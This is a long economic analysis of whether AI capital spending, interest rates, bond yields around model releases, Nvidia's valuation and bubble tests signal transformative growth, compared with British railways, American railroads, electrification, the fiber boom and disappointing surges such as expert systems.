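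Van Nieuwerburgh writes that arrangements like this "transform rather than eliminate risk". Meta's arrangement obscures who owes what, but it does not show that Meta is taking risks with other people's money. Lenders probably bear more of the risk at smaller computing firms, which have less income to fall back on. But according to Yicai, chip makers often guarantee the resale value of the chips these firms use as collateral, so the chip makers would bear some of the losses.

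### Careers and copying

Venture fund managers commonly receive 20% of a fund's profits and bear almost none of its losses. Suppose a manager can invest $100 million in a company that is certain to return $150 million, or in one with a 5% chance of returning $2.5 billion. The manager would earn $10 million from the safe company and an average of $24 million from the long shot, even though the long shot returns an average of only $125 million to the fund. Managers who follow this incentive will back more long shots than their clients would want. Contracts reduce the incentive by calculating the 20% on the whole fund's profits, and managers with bad records will struggle to raise another fund.

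Copying other investors can also help a fund manager's career. Keynes wrote in 1936 that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally." A manager who avoids AI may lose clients years before a crash proves the decision right, while one who loses money along with everyone else can blame the market.

Investors also copy each other because they assume that others have done the research. If two firms invest in a company after studying it carefully and eight more follow them, the ten investments reflect only two independent judgments.

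It is hard to say how much of this is happening in AI, because investors who independently reached the same conclusion would also buy at the same time. Executives at listed companies also face some pressure to spend less. Yicai reports that the Fed found worries about corporate spending and borrowing were holding back share prices.

### Shortages

Shortages of chips, electricity and building sites can keep spending below what companies want. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks reliable power, transmission lines and suitable land matter as much to the expansion as better models and chips. Older data centers are often little help, because a rack of current AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, while a traditional rack draws 5–10. In his talk, he described record-low vacancy rates and record rent increases, and said developers were building only when they had a tenant.

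Full data centers show that tenants want more space, but not that AI users will pay for it, since many of the tenants are companies competing with each other in AI.

A shortage can also raise spending by raising prices. Suppose companies want 150 racks at $4 million each, but factories can make only 100. Sellers raise the price until buyers want no more than 100. If that price is $5 million, buyers spend $500 million instead of the $600 million they had planned. If it is $7 million, they spend $700 million. Meta's decision to raise its capex forecast by $10 billion, mostly because of component prices, resembles the $7 million case.

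Missing power connections are more likely to hold spending down. A company that can't get electricity for a campus can't use the chips, so it delays buying both the campus and the chips. Late deliveries also held spending down, leading Microsoft to cut its capex guidance slightly in October. Shortages probably hide some demand, but far too little to explain why companies spend so much less than the optimal amount in Epoch AI's model of full automation.

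### Benefits that sellers don't capture

Companies invest for profit, but Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that profit is only about 3% of a new technology's value to society. The commonly quoted version of his estimate is 2%. At those rates, each dollar of profit would come with $33–50 of total benefit.

Nordhaus's 3% applies only to profits above the normal return on an investment. The $467 billion a year that the hyperscalers' equipment has to earn includes only a normal return, so dividing it by 3% doesn't show that the companies expect benefits of more than $15 trillion. Their spending doesn't reveal how much they expect to earn above the normal return.

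There is also some direct evidence of benefits that AI companies don't capture as revenue. Economists call this consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Stanford HAI reports a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who asked 2,000 people in early 2026 how much money they would accept to give up all generative AI tools for a month. The average among US users was $125. Across about 115 million adult users, that comes to a surplus of $172 billion a year. The estimate a year earlier was $112 billion.

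The total depends heavily on a minority of users who value the tools highly. The median user asked for only $11.40 to give them up. If everyone valued the tools at that amount, the annual benefit would be about $16 billion. People also tend to demand more money to give something up than they would pay to get it.

Even the full $172 billion is only about 0.5% of US GDP, but it leaves out gains to businesses that use AI and to people outside the United States. The figure supports the view that users gain a lot more than AI companies' profits suggest, but is far from showing that they gain 30 times as much.

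### Which distortions matter most

In venture capital, the main distortion depends on the size of the round. Small, early rounds are mostly long shots, and fund managers' pay encourages such bets. In the largest rounds, where most of the money goes, the main problem is that suppliers invest in their own customers. Anthropic's public offering in November eases this concern for that company, since many buyers with no chips or computing to sell paid an even higher price.

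Races between companies look like the largest reason to discount hyperscalers' spending as a sign of what they expect. Hyperscalers still pay for most of their investment from their own profits, so they would bear most of the losses, and their executives don't receive a fifth of the gains on each project. The motive to defend existing profits is strong enough to explain much of their spending, even if they don't expect faster economic growth. The BIS paper's factor of 1.5 is a reasonable first correction, although it comes from a single model.

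Uncaptured benefits could outweigh that correction. They increase how much the economy gains for each dollar of profit, whereas a race affects how accurately spending reflects expected profits. A hyperscaler might expect only ordinary profits from AI and still think it will make its customers much richer. The 3% gain in GDP that remains after correcting for a race is therefore compatible with a much larger benefit to everyone else, but the companies' spending is almost no help in estimating the size of that benefit.

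## What share prices and interest rates add

A few companies and funds decide most of the spending on AI, but far more people influence stock and bond prices. Anyone who thinks Nvidia is overvalued can bet against its shares, which is nearly impossible with a private funding round, and traders who spot a mispriced stock or bond can profit from correcting it. Government bond prices also reflect expectations about the whole economy. Much faster growth would change how everyone saves and borrows, so investors who expected it should pay different prices for bonds, whichever company brings it about.

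### Why faster growth should raise interest rates

Suppose someone lends $1 today at a real interest rate of r, which is the interest rate after subtracting expected inflation. Next year they get back 1 + r dollars. They have lent the right amount when the last dollar is worth as much to them either way:

value of $1 today = β × s × (1 + r) × value of $1 next year

Here β is slightly below 1 because people are impatient, and s is the chance of being alive to spend the money. People who expect to be much richer next year will get less out of an extra dollar then, so they want to save less and borrow more. The interest rate has to rise until the two sides of the equation are equal again. If people think they may be dead next year, s falls and they also want to save less, so the rate again has to rise.

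With a standard formula for the value of an extra dollar, this becomes

r ≈ ρ + d + g/σ

where ρ measures impatience, d is the yearly risk of extinction, g is growth in consumption per person, and σ is how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. If ρ is 1%, σ is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Uncertainty about growth lowers the rate, because people save more when they fear bad years.

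In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI. Because real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low at the time, they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly wrong about it.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) tested the link between growth and interest rates in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecast by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. The estimates ranged from 0.2 to 1 point, and changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates.

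If the half-point relationship held far outside the range of the data, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% would add about 15 points to real rates, which would be obvious. A rise to 5%, enough to count as transformative, would add only about 1.6 points.

### What long-term rates can rule out

On March 31, 2026, the 30-year real interest rate in the United States was 2.75%, according to the Mercatus Center's podcast interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Halperin said this was the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within the historical range, and far below what it would be if investors shared the expectations of people in San Francisco about AI. He also said an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect in interest rates. Long-term rates had risen by 3 to 4 percentage points since the worst of the pandemic, probably because of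 monetary policy.

The argument counts strongly against near-certainty of explosive growth but only weakly against a moderate chance of it. At a normal real interest rate of 2%, a bond that pays $1 in 30 years costs about 55 cents. If investors see a 20% chance that explosive growth or extinction will make that dollar almost worthless to them, they will pay about 20% less, or 44 cents. That raises the interest rate to only 2.8%.

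| Chance that the dollar will be almost worthless to investors | 30-year real rate, if the normal rate is 2% |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 4.4% |
| 90% | 10.1% |

The rate in March is therefore compatible with a 20% chance of explosive growth or extinction if the normal rate is 2%, and with no chance if it is 2.75%. Nobody knows the normal rate precisely enough to choose between these estimates.

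Halperin also thinks borrowing to build data centers is probably already raising interest rates. To that extent, higher rates add no evidence beyond the spending itself.

Other economists doubt that growth has much influence on real rates. Econbrowser's *What is the new normal for the real interest rate?* (2015) describes long-run data from many countries that give "little support" to the idea that growth is the main driver. Chow and colleagues reply that such studies usually estimate expected inflation from past inflation, a method that can be badly wrong, and that old government bonds carried a serious risk of default. Their use of inflation-protected bonds is an improvement, but reliable data on these bonds go back only a few decades.

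Growth caused by AI might not raise interest rates, even if growth normally does. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Interest rates depend on how much people will value an extra dollar. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that if AI keeps creating new products that people badly want, extra money could stay valuable however rich everyone becomes. The same would be true if people cared only about being richer than their neighbors.

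The gains from AI could also go to people who do not buy bonds. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In this model, AI can enrich shareholders while workers, who hold safer assets, lose income. Workers who expect to be poorer want to save more, which lowers the interest rate. This is a serious objection because AI that replaces most labor is the kind that could produce explosive growth.

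### Bond yields around model releases

The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI, so Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at how rates changed around releases of new AI models. The paper's July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured the yields on US government bonds. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at the current price, so it falls when the price rises.

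Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began roughly 10 to 15 trading days before a release, possibly because outside testers often get early access. Yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell, so lower expected inflation cannot fully explain the fall.

Many other things moved bond markets in those years, so Andrews and Farboodi replaced the release dates with random ones, keeping the number in each year the same. They repeated this 5,000 times to see how often chance alone produced such a large change. In a second test, they kept the release dates but shifted the bond data by up to 199 trading days in either direction.

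They also sorted the releases by whether each seemed to be good news about AI progress, using predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus of when the first general AI system will arrive. The median predicted date moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme if the releases had no effect, corrected for the number of bonds tested.

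| Releases | Random dates, 15 days either side | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted data, 15 days | Shifted data, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with faster expected progress | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with slower expected progress | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is fairly strong for the good-news releases and absent for the others. Over the shorter window, yields also tended to fall more when forecasters moved their date closer by a larger amount, but that relationship disappears over the longer window.

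The result holds when any single release is dropped, which matters because GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. It can lose statistical significance if two or three particular releases are dropped.

A bigger problem is that the result seems to depend on which models are studied. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) covers 47 models, including 23 "open" ones that anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the release of closed models but rose by about as much around the release of open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date closer and those that moved it further away. Andrews and Farboodi report that their results are similar when they add Meta and DeepSeek, which mainly released open models, but Björkegren's sample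 includes many more open models.

Neither Nvidia's shares nor the S&P 500 moved much more around the releases than around random dates. This is surprising, because if the releases contained enough news about AI to move the government bond market, Nvidia's shares should probably have moved as well.

The effects also add up to an implausibly large total. If 30 releases each lowered yields by 0.1 points, they lowered them by 3 points. Yet by March 2026 the 30-year real rate was at its highest in two decades, so other news would have had to raise yields by even more. The pattern around good-news releases is worth taking seriously, but it is not yet an established effect of AI.

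### Why good news about AI might lower yields

Andrews and Farboodi have become much less sure of what the fall in yields means. The first version of *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) covered releases in 2023 and 2024 and suggested that they "may have fueled pessimism" about AI's effects. In September 2025 they still interpreted the fall as a sign of lower expected growth, less fear of extreme outcomes, or both. By July 2026 they had found that yields fell mainly around good news about AI progress, which is hard to reconcile with simple disappointment. They now say their data cannot settle which explanation is right, and conclude only that investors seem to take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

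Lower expected growth is the explanation that follows most directly from the interest rate formula. If this is right, each release reduced expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points. Thirty releases would have reduced it by 1.5 points, which is most of the growth that a rich country normally expects. A loss that large is hard to believe, even though investors could expect AI to improve quickly and still make most people poorer.

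Investors might instead have become less worried about extinction, or less hopeful about a world without scarcity. Either change would affect bond prices in the same way, because money would be useless in both outcomes. To explain the fall in yields, investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have to drop by about 0.1 percentage points per release, or 2.9 points in total. Their initial estimate would therefore have to be at least 2.9% a year, which amounts to 59% over 30 years.

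Andrews and Farboodi also test this explanation. An ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-protected one that mature on the same day would be equally useless after a catastrophe, so a change in the chance of catastrophe should move both prices by the same proportion. But at maturities of nine years or more, the prices of ordinary bonds rose more than those of inflation-protected ones. Fear of extreme outcomes therefore cannot explain the whole result.

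A third possibility is that good news about AI makes people want more safe assets. Workers may save more because they fear for their jobs, as in Maresca's model. Wealthy shareholders may save much of what they gain from rising AI shares and put some of it into bonds. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, a commentary by the large bond investor PIMCO, argues that AI could lower interest rates in the medium term for reasons like these, even if it eventually raises growth.

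The last explanation is that AI improves the government's finances. Lustig, Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that tax revenue rises with the economy but much government spending does not. They cite official estimates that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly, the government would lose $572 billion of revenue over a decade and save only $43 billion on programs such as Social Security. Faster growth would do the reverse and make government debt safer. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth would lower yields by about 0.7 points if markets took full account of it.

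Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on ten-year bonds fell by 0.09 points around the 17 releases they considered. By their figures, investors would respond this way if each release raised expected productivity growth by about 0.013 points, or 0.2 points for all 17. Even this optimistic explanation implies only a modest gain. The cost of insuring against a US government default also changed little, which is some evidence against the explanation.

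Demand for safe assets seems the most plausible of these explanations, because it fits a fall in yields after good news and does not require investors to expect a much poorer economy. But this explanation is compatible with almost any growth forecast, so the bond market's reaction is weak evidence of whether investors expect AI to transform the economy.

### What Nvidia's share price assumes

In 2024 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, used Nvidia's market value to estimate how much revenue investors expected from AI. He calculated how much Nvidia's profits would have to rise for its shares to be priced like those of other companies, and what chip sales those profits would require. He then estimated how much AI software would have to earn to pay for the chips and the data centers around them. He concluded that investors expected AI to create a few trillion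 dollars of value a year, or a couple of percent of world output, but not to automate a large share of jobs.

The same method works with newer figures. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, put Nvidia's market value at $4.49 trillion in March 2026. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* reports Nvidia revenue of $81.6 billion for the quarter that ended in April, including $75.2 billion from data centers. The calculation below assumes that a mature company is worth 20 times its yearly profit and that Nvidia keeps half its revenue as profit.

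| Step | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's market value | 4,490 |
| Yearly profit that justifies it, at 20 times profit | 225 |
| Yearly revenue, if half of it is profit | 449 |
| Data center sales, at 92% of revenue | 414 |
| Yearly cost of complete data centers, if Nvidia's products are 57% of it | 726 |
| Yearly revenue needed to pay for them | 1,160 |

The 57% comes from Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for a typical AI campus. The last step uses the 40% user cost from the repayment calculation. If equipment lasts four years, a company that buys the same amount each year ends up with four years' worth of equipment, so it has to earn 1.6 times its yearly spending.

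Revenue of $1.2 trillion a year would be about six times what the generative AI market earned in August 2026, but only around 1% of world output. If customers valued AI at twice what they paid for it, the benefit would be about 2% of world output, close to Todd's 2024 answer.

Nvidia's revenue was already running at $326 billion a year, so sales had to rise by only 38% and then stay at that level to justify its March share price. The implied spending on data centers, $726 billion a year, is also below what the hyperscalers expected to spend in 2026. Investors were therefore pricing in a lasting boom but not continued acceleration.

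The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If competition cut Nvidia's profit margin from 50% to 30%, the company would need two-thirds more revenue to earn the same profit, and the AI market would have to be two-thirds larger. If mature companies were worth 25 times their profit, Nvidia's sales would have to rise by only 10%.

A share price also averages over very different futures. Nvidia's could mean that investors were sure of a 38% rise in profit, or that they saw a 90% chance of no growth and a 10% chance of profits nearly five times as high. In the first case they would expect a large industry, while in the second they would be betting partly on something much bigger.

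### Growth, or a larger share of the profits

Even a certain forecast of faster growth would not necessarily raise share prices. Growth increases future dividends, but it also raises the interest rate that investors use to value them. For a share whose dividend grows at a steady rate g forever,

price ÷ yearly dividend = 1 / (r − g)

If σ is 1, the interest rate rises by one point for every extra point of growth, so neither r − g nor this ratio changes. If σ is 0.5, the interest rate rises by two points. With impatience of 1%, an increase in growth from 2% to 5% would then cut the ratio from 33 to 17. If σ is above 1, faster growth raises the ratio. Economists disagree about σ, which is one reason Chow and colleagues prefer interest rates to share prices as a guide. The disagreement also adds to the doubts about Wachter and Wachter's estimate from dividend yields.

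A more ordinary problem with using AI companies' share prices to measure growth is that they can rise when those companies take profits from others. Suppose an AI developer takes $10 billion a year in profit from older software companies. If investors value all of these companies at 20 times profit, the developer gains $200 billion in market value and the software companies lose the same amount. Investors were right to pay more for the AI developer, but the economy has not grown. Some of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation presumably reflects profits that investors expect it to take from other companies.

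Transfers between companies cancel out when the value of all companies is added up, but gains made at workers' expense still raise the total. If profits rose from 10% to 15% of national income at the expense of wages, companies could become 50% more valuable without any extra growth. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi note that AI firms could become very profitable by replacing workers at slightly lower cost, without necessarily making the economy grow much faster.

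The largest gains could also go to people who hold no AI shares. Chow and colleagues mention that a government might nationalize a company that developed transformative AI, or the company might have promised to give away its profits. In either case, a low share price would not mean that investors expected little from the technology.

### Tests for a bubble

Share prices are a poor guide to future profits if investors are buying mainly because they expect to sell to someone else at a higher price. Economists call the part of a price that future profits cannot justify a bubble. Since nobody knows future profits, most statistical tests look at how the price has moved. They estimate δ in

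price today = δ × previous price + other terms

If δ is 1, the price moves without a pattern. If δ is above 1, increases tend to lead to larger increases, and this explosive growth counts as a sign of a bubble in the tests.

*Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2025) found bubbles between December 2022 and January 2025 in the Nasdaq and in all of the seven largest US technology stocks except Apple. In *From Innovation to Speculation*, the same economists describe the exuberance as concentrated in a few companies such as Nvidia.

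Sharp swings in a share price can make such tests unreliable, so Sarkar and Wells developed one that allows for them. They still found widespread signs of bubbles in stocks linked to AI. The strongest recent signs were in Alphabet and in TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips. One of their charts shows a bubble in Nvidia from January to August 2024. Nvidia's share price rose from about $18 in January 2023 to $147 in November 2024, after that bubble had ended, so a bubble in this statistical sense can end without a crash.

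*Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a more basic problem, that a standard test for bubbles can mistake a technology boom for one. When companies adopt an important new technology, their expected profits can rise faster and faster for several years, and a sensible share price will do the same. The test wrongly found a bubble in 93–100% of simulated markets that had a technology boom and no bubble.

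They then estimated how far productivity, patents and investment in information technology could explain the rise in share prices, and tested the unexplained part for signs of a bubble. For the dot-com boom, signs of a bubble remained from December 1999 to March 2000. For the AI boom from 2020 to 2025, none remained in the market as a whole, although Tesla and Apple still showed some.

This is good evidence that the earlier tests overstated the case for a bubble. It is weaker evidence that no bubble exists, because Chen and colleagues subtract technology investment, among other things. If overexcited investors drive up share prices and companies respond by building too many data centers, the adjustment will count part of the bubble as real technological progress. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and say only that their result limits how large a bubble could be. Their data also end in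 2025, before hyperscaler spending roughly doubled and Anthropic sold shares to the public.

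## What followed earlier infrastructure booms

Earlier booms offer a more direct check on whether investment forecasts economic change than statistical tests of share prices, which can show, at best, that investors are paying too much. Economic historians have estimated what some of these booms returned to investors and how much they added to output, and the results for investors and for output often differ. People who bought British railway shares at their 1845 peak had lost almost two-thirds of their money by the end of 1849, but railways made their largest contribution to British productivity growth in the following 20 years.

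### British railways in the 1840s

British railway builders needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell. Parliament approved 91 miles of new line in 1843 and almost 9,400 miles over the next four years (Odlyzko 2010, *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*). Companies left many of these lines unbuilt, but the network still grew from 2,240 miles in 1844 to 6,621 in 1850. Almost all the money came from private individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. Spending peaked at about £44 million in 1847, when the national government's whole budget was about £50 million.

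Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, argues that bad forecasts of cost and revenue caused the fall in share prices, and that accounting fraud, which is often blamed, only hid the problem for a while. The last row of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Per mile of new line | Promised | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | about £20,000 | about £30,000–40,000 |
| Yearly revenue | £2,000 | about £1,000–1,500 |
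| Yearly revenue per £100 of cost | £10 | £2.50–5 |

The companies also had to pay for coal, staff and repairs out of that revenue before shareholders received anything.

Historians disagree about how foolish the railway investors were. Odlyzko thinks they ignored reliable evidence that there would be too little traffic. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, found that share prices reflected the next changes in dividends quite accurately but not the later ones, which suggests that investors were sensible but assumed a few good years would continue. Most of the capital came from experienced investors, often with local knowledge, according to the history website Railway Mania.

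Shares in a new technology can fall even if nobody has made a mistake. While the technology is small, its failure would hurt few people, so investors accept a low return on it. Once the whole economy is likely to depend on it, they want a higher return for the extra risk, and share prices fall. Campbell and Turner (2010) tested for this in *'The Greatest Bubble in History'* and found little evidence that it happened with railways.

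Investors had also drawn the wrong lesson from an earlier boom. Britain had a railway mania in the mid-1830s, about half as large as the one in the 1840s, and share prices fell then too. But the lines were doing well a few years later, which made the crash look premature. Investors who remembered this had some reason to dismiss the skeptics of 1845.

In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) estimates that railways added 0.16 percentage points a year to the growth of British output per worker from 1830 to 1850, 0.26 points from 1850 to 1870, and only 0.07 points from 1870 to 1910. By 1870 railways had raised output per worker by about 9%. These figures leave out benefits to other industries that railway companies didn't charge for, though Crafts thinks those were negligible before 1850. The British economy grew by 2.4% a year from 1831 to 1873, up from 1.7% in the preceding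 half-century, so railways account for only part of a fairly modest acceleration.

### American railroads

At the end of 1893, the business weekly Bradstreet's counted 126 American railroad companies in receivership, meaning courts had taken control of them because they couldn't pay their debts. These companies had 43,047 miles of line, or 24% of the national total.

Giesecke, Longstaff and colleagues (2010) calculate in *Corporate Bond Default Risk* that from 1873 to 1875, during a railroad crisis, defaults came to 36% of the face value of all US corporate bonds. But the track remained when its owners went bankrupt. Courts sold 259 railroads through foreclosure in the ten years to 1893, and the buyers could run trains on lines that someone else had paid to build. In *Macroeconomic Effects of Corporate Default Crises*, Giesecke, Longstaff and colleagues (2012) also found that waves of bond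 defaults did much less damage to the wider economy than banking crises.

Estimates of what the railroads added to output have risen over time. In 1964 Robert Fogel calculated that without them the US economy of 1890 would have been only about 2.7% smaller, because transport would have cost more and people would have abandoned some farmland. Donaldson and Hornbeck, in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, instead used the effect of better access to markets on land values. They found that removing the railroads would have cut the value of farmland by 64%, equivalent to a loss of about 3.2% for the economy. Extra canals would have avoided only 13% of the fall in land values.

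Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, argue that both estimates are too low because they assume factories were already producing the right amount. In the census data, manufacturers spent only about 80 cents on workers, materials and capital for each dollar of sales. If a railroad lets a factory sell another $100 of goods at that ratio, the economy gains $100 of output for $80 of inputs, a $20 benefit that Fogel's method misses. Adding up these gains, they estimate a further loss of 5.5% without railroads, for a total of 8.2%. The loss rises to 27% if many immigrants would have stayed away, but much of that reflects a smaller population rather than poorer people.

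The $8 billion invested in railroads by 1890 returned an estimated 48% a year to society. The railroad companies captured only 7% of that return, which gave them about 3.4% a year when the average mortgage rate was 8%. An investor who correctly predicted that railroads would transform the country could still have earned more by lending to farmers.

Even so, the effect on growth was small. Spread over the 60 years after the first lines opened, 8.2% is about 0.14 percentage points a year.

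### Electrification

The first commercial power stations in the United States opened in the early 1880s. Building the generators and power lines took decades and cost relatively little each year. In Van Nieuwerburgh's comparison, electrification was the smallest of the American booms relative to GDP.

Investors' returns depended on when they bought and on how much the company had borrowed. Samuel Insull's group of utilities, one of the largest in the United States, collapsed under its debts in 1932. The collapse ruined many small shareholders, but the utilities' customers went on using electricity.

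The economic historian Paul David, whom Crafts cites, puts electricity's main boost to American growth about 40 years after the first power stations. Crafts puts the delay for James Watt's steam engine at about 80 years. The way factories adopted electricity explains much of its delay. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned long shafts, with belts running from the shafts to every machine. When owners switched to electricity, many replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, which saved some coal but changed little else.

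The larger gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work was done, and build single-story factories instead of stacking machines around the shafts. But this meant redesigning or replacing the factory, and an owner with a sound building had little reason to hurry.

The power companies' spending was a poor guide to when electrification would bring economic gains and how large they would be. That spending covered the cost of supplying electricity, but most of the delay and much of the eventual gain depended on what customers did with their factories.

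### Telecommunications and fiber, 1996–2001

A 1996 law opened American telephone markets to more competition, and companies raced to build long-distance fiber-optic networks. Odlyzko puts the cost of the new US networks on the order of $100 billion. Internet traffic was roughly doubling each year, but WorldCom executives told audiences that it was doubling every 100 days, which would mean growing more than 12-fold in a year. Equipment makers were also learning to send many more signals through each strand of fiber, so capacity grew faster than the amount of cable.

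Telecom companies had borrowed heavily to build networks, and many could not repay their debts when prices fell. WorldCom, Global Crossing and 360networks all went bankrupt, as FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania* recounts. Other companies bought their networks cheaply, and people later used the spare capacity for video and cloud computing.

The gain in productivity came sooner than with steam or electricity. US output per hour grew by 1.54% a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 2.43% a year from 1996 to 2001. In the figures that Crafts uses, information and communications technology accounts for almost all of the increase, but this includes computers, software and chips as well as telecom equipment. Fiber probably accounted for a small part of the increase.

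### Testing the spending formula on telecom

Wachter and Wachter's formula infers a jump in productivity from four years of capital spending. Applied to telecom, it should show what investors in 2000 would have concluded from the fiber boom:

productivity factor = (four-year spending / starting stock + 1 − d) / (1 + 3d)

Here d is the depreciation rate. The starting stock is yearly spending before the boom divided by d, so the result depends on how far spending rose, not on the dollar amount. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that telecom investment averaged 1.1% of GDP during the boom. The level before the boom depends on which companies and equipment count as telecom, so the table gives results for two assumed levels. Spending is measured relative to GDP, so the factors show growth beyond that of the economy.

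| Assumed spending before the boom | 10% depreciation | 15% depreciation | 25% depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of GDP | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.75% of GDP | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Telecom networks last longer than AI chips, so the middle column is probably the most realistic. It implies a productivity gain of 20–50% for telecom, compared with 170% for AI. Even if telecom spending had stayed at its peak of about 1.5% of GDP for all four years, the largest factor in the table would be only 2.1. Investment in AI therefore implies a much larger productivity gain than investment in fiber did.

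With the same 15% return and one-third share of income for equipment that Wachter and Wachter use for AI, a factor of 1.2–1.5 would add about 0.9–1.5% to GDP. A network 20–50% larger also costs 20–50% more to maintain, so telecom companies should have kept spending more than before the boom. Instead, they cut their budgets sharply, and several of the biggest builders failed.

The formula was wrong about what the builders would earn, but it is much harder to fault as a forecast for the economy. If productivity growth had stayed at its 1991–95 rate, output per hour in 2001 would have been about 5% lower. That difference is several times the gain implied by telecom spending, though other technology produced most of it.

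The technology also improved by far more than 50%. In the formula, higher productivity makes equipment more valuable, but in telecom it made the equipment companies already owned less valuable. When one strand of fiber can carry the traffic of many, the others are worth less. Demand has to grow faster than capacity to prevent this, and in 2000 it didn't. AI companies face the same risk if better chips and more efficient models lower the cost of computing faster than customers find uses for it.

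### Why large gains left growth much the same

The table combines Crafts's estimates for British railways with those for American information technology.

| Technology and period | Percentage points added to yearly growth in labor productivity |
|---|---|
| British railways, 1830–50 | 0.16 |
| British railways, 1850–70 | 0.26 |
| British railways, 1870–1910 | 0.07 |
| US information technology, 1974–90 | 0.68 |
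| US information technology, 1991–95 | 0.87 |
| US information technology, 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Railways contributed less to growth once the main lines were in place. The American productivity boom also ended, and growth in output per hour fell back to 1.5% a year in the business cycle before late 2019. Both times output stayed higher but the boost to growth was temporary, which helps explain how growth can stay roughly constant through a long series of important inventions.

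*The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) compares steam, electricity and information technology, and finds that information technology was already making a relatively large contribution to growth before 1995. People were disappointed because they had expected more. Raising growth from 2% to 5% a year would take an extra 3 percentage points, well above what information technology contributed at its peak.

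The record of earlier booms is a strong reason to doubt that heavy spending alone signals transformative change, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI could cause such change. Railways and fiber made workers more productive but could not take over most of their jobs or do scientific research, and the case for explosive growth depends on AI doing both.

### Surges that disappointed

Railways, electricity and the internet are also well remembered, so relying on them as examples makes investors' judgment look better than it was. A fair sample has to include investment surges in technologies that delivered much less in their own time.

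In the 1980s companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that followed rules drawn from interviews with specialists. Some worked well. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one to put together customers' orders and estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year. But the rules were expensive to maintain, and the programs failed on cases nobody had foreseen. The market for the specialized computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987. American productivity grew by only about 1.4–1.5% a year from the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s, with no sign of an effect from expert systems.

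Venture capital firms put more than $25 billion into clean energy start-ups from 2006 to 2011 and lost over half of it. Many of the start-ups were developing new kinds of solar panel, and Chinese factories making the ordinary kind undercut them. Solar panels became about 90% cheaper over the next decade. The investors were right that solar power would become important, but they backed the wrong companies and needed results sooner than factories could deliver them.

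A much larger sample also gives reason for caution. In *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, Warren and Gildea (2026) describe a study of nearly 800 technologies, about 200 of which had a boom that required physical construction. Three in four of those booms ended in a bust, in which share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. Examples include British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. The losses of British railway investors look fairly ordinary by comparison, though the result depends on how the study defines a boom and a bust.

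### Two explanations for the delay

The economist Carlota Perez argues that busts are a normal stage in the spread of a major technology. Her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* divides each technological revolution into two periods, installation and deployment. During installation, financiers invest heavily in the new technology, build more than anyone needs and drive share prices far above what profits can support. After the crash that follows, governments and companies adapt their rules and ways of working. During deployment, the technology spreads through the rest of the economy and most people start to benefit.

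British railways and fiber fit this account well. In both cases, speculation paid for networks that cautious investors would have built more slowly, and later users got them cheaply. The account is less useful for prediction. Perez describes only five revolutions since the 1770s, and their turning points are easier to identify afterwards than at the time. Expert systems had a crash but no period of wide deployment, so a bust is not evidence that benefits will follow. Perez has also described AI as part of the computing revolution that began in the 1970s. If she is right, today's spending might belong to a late stage of that revolution.

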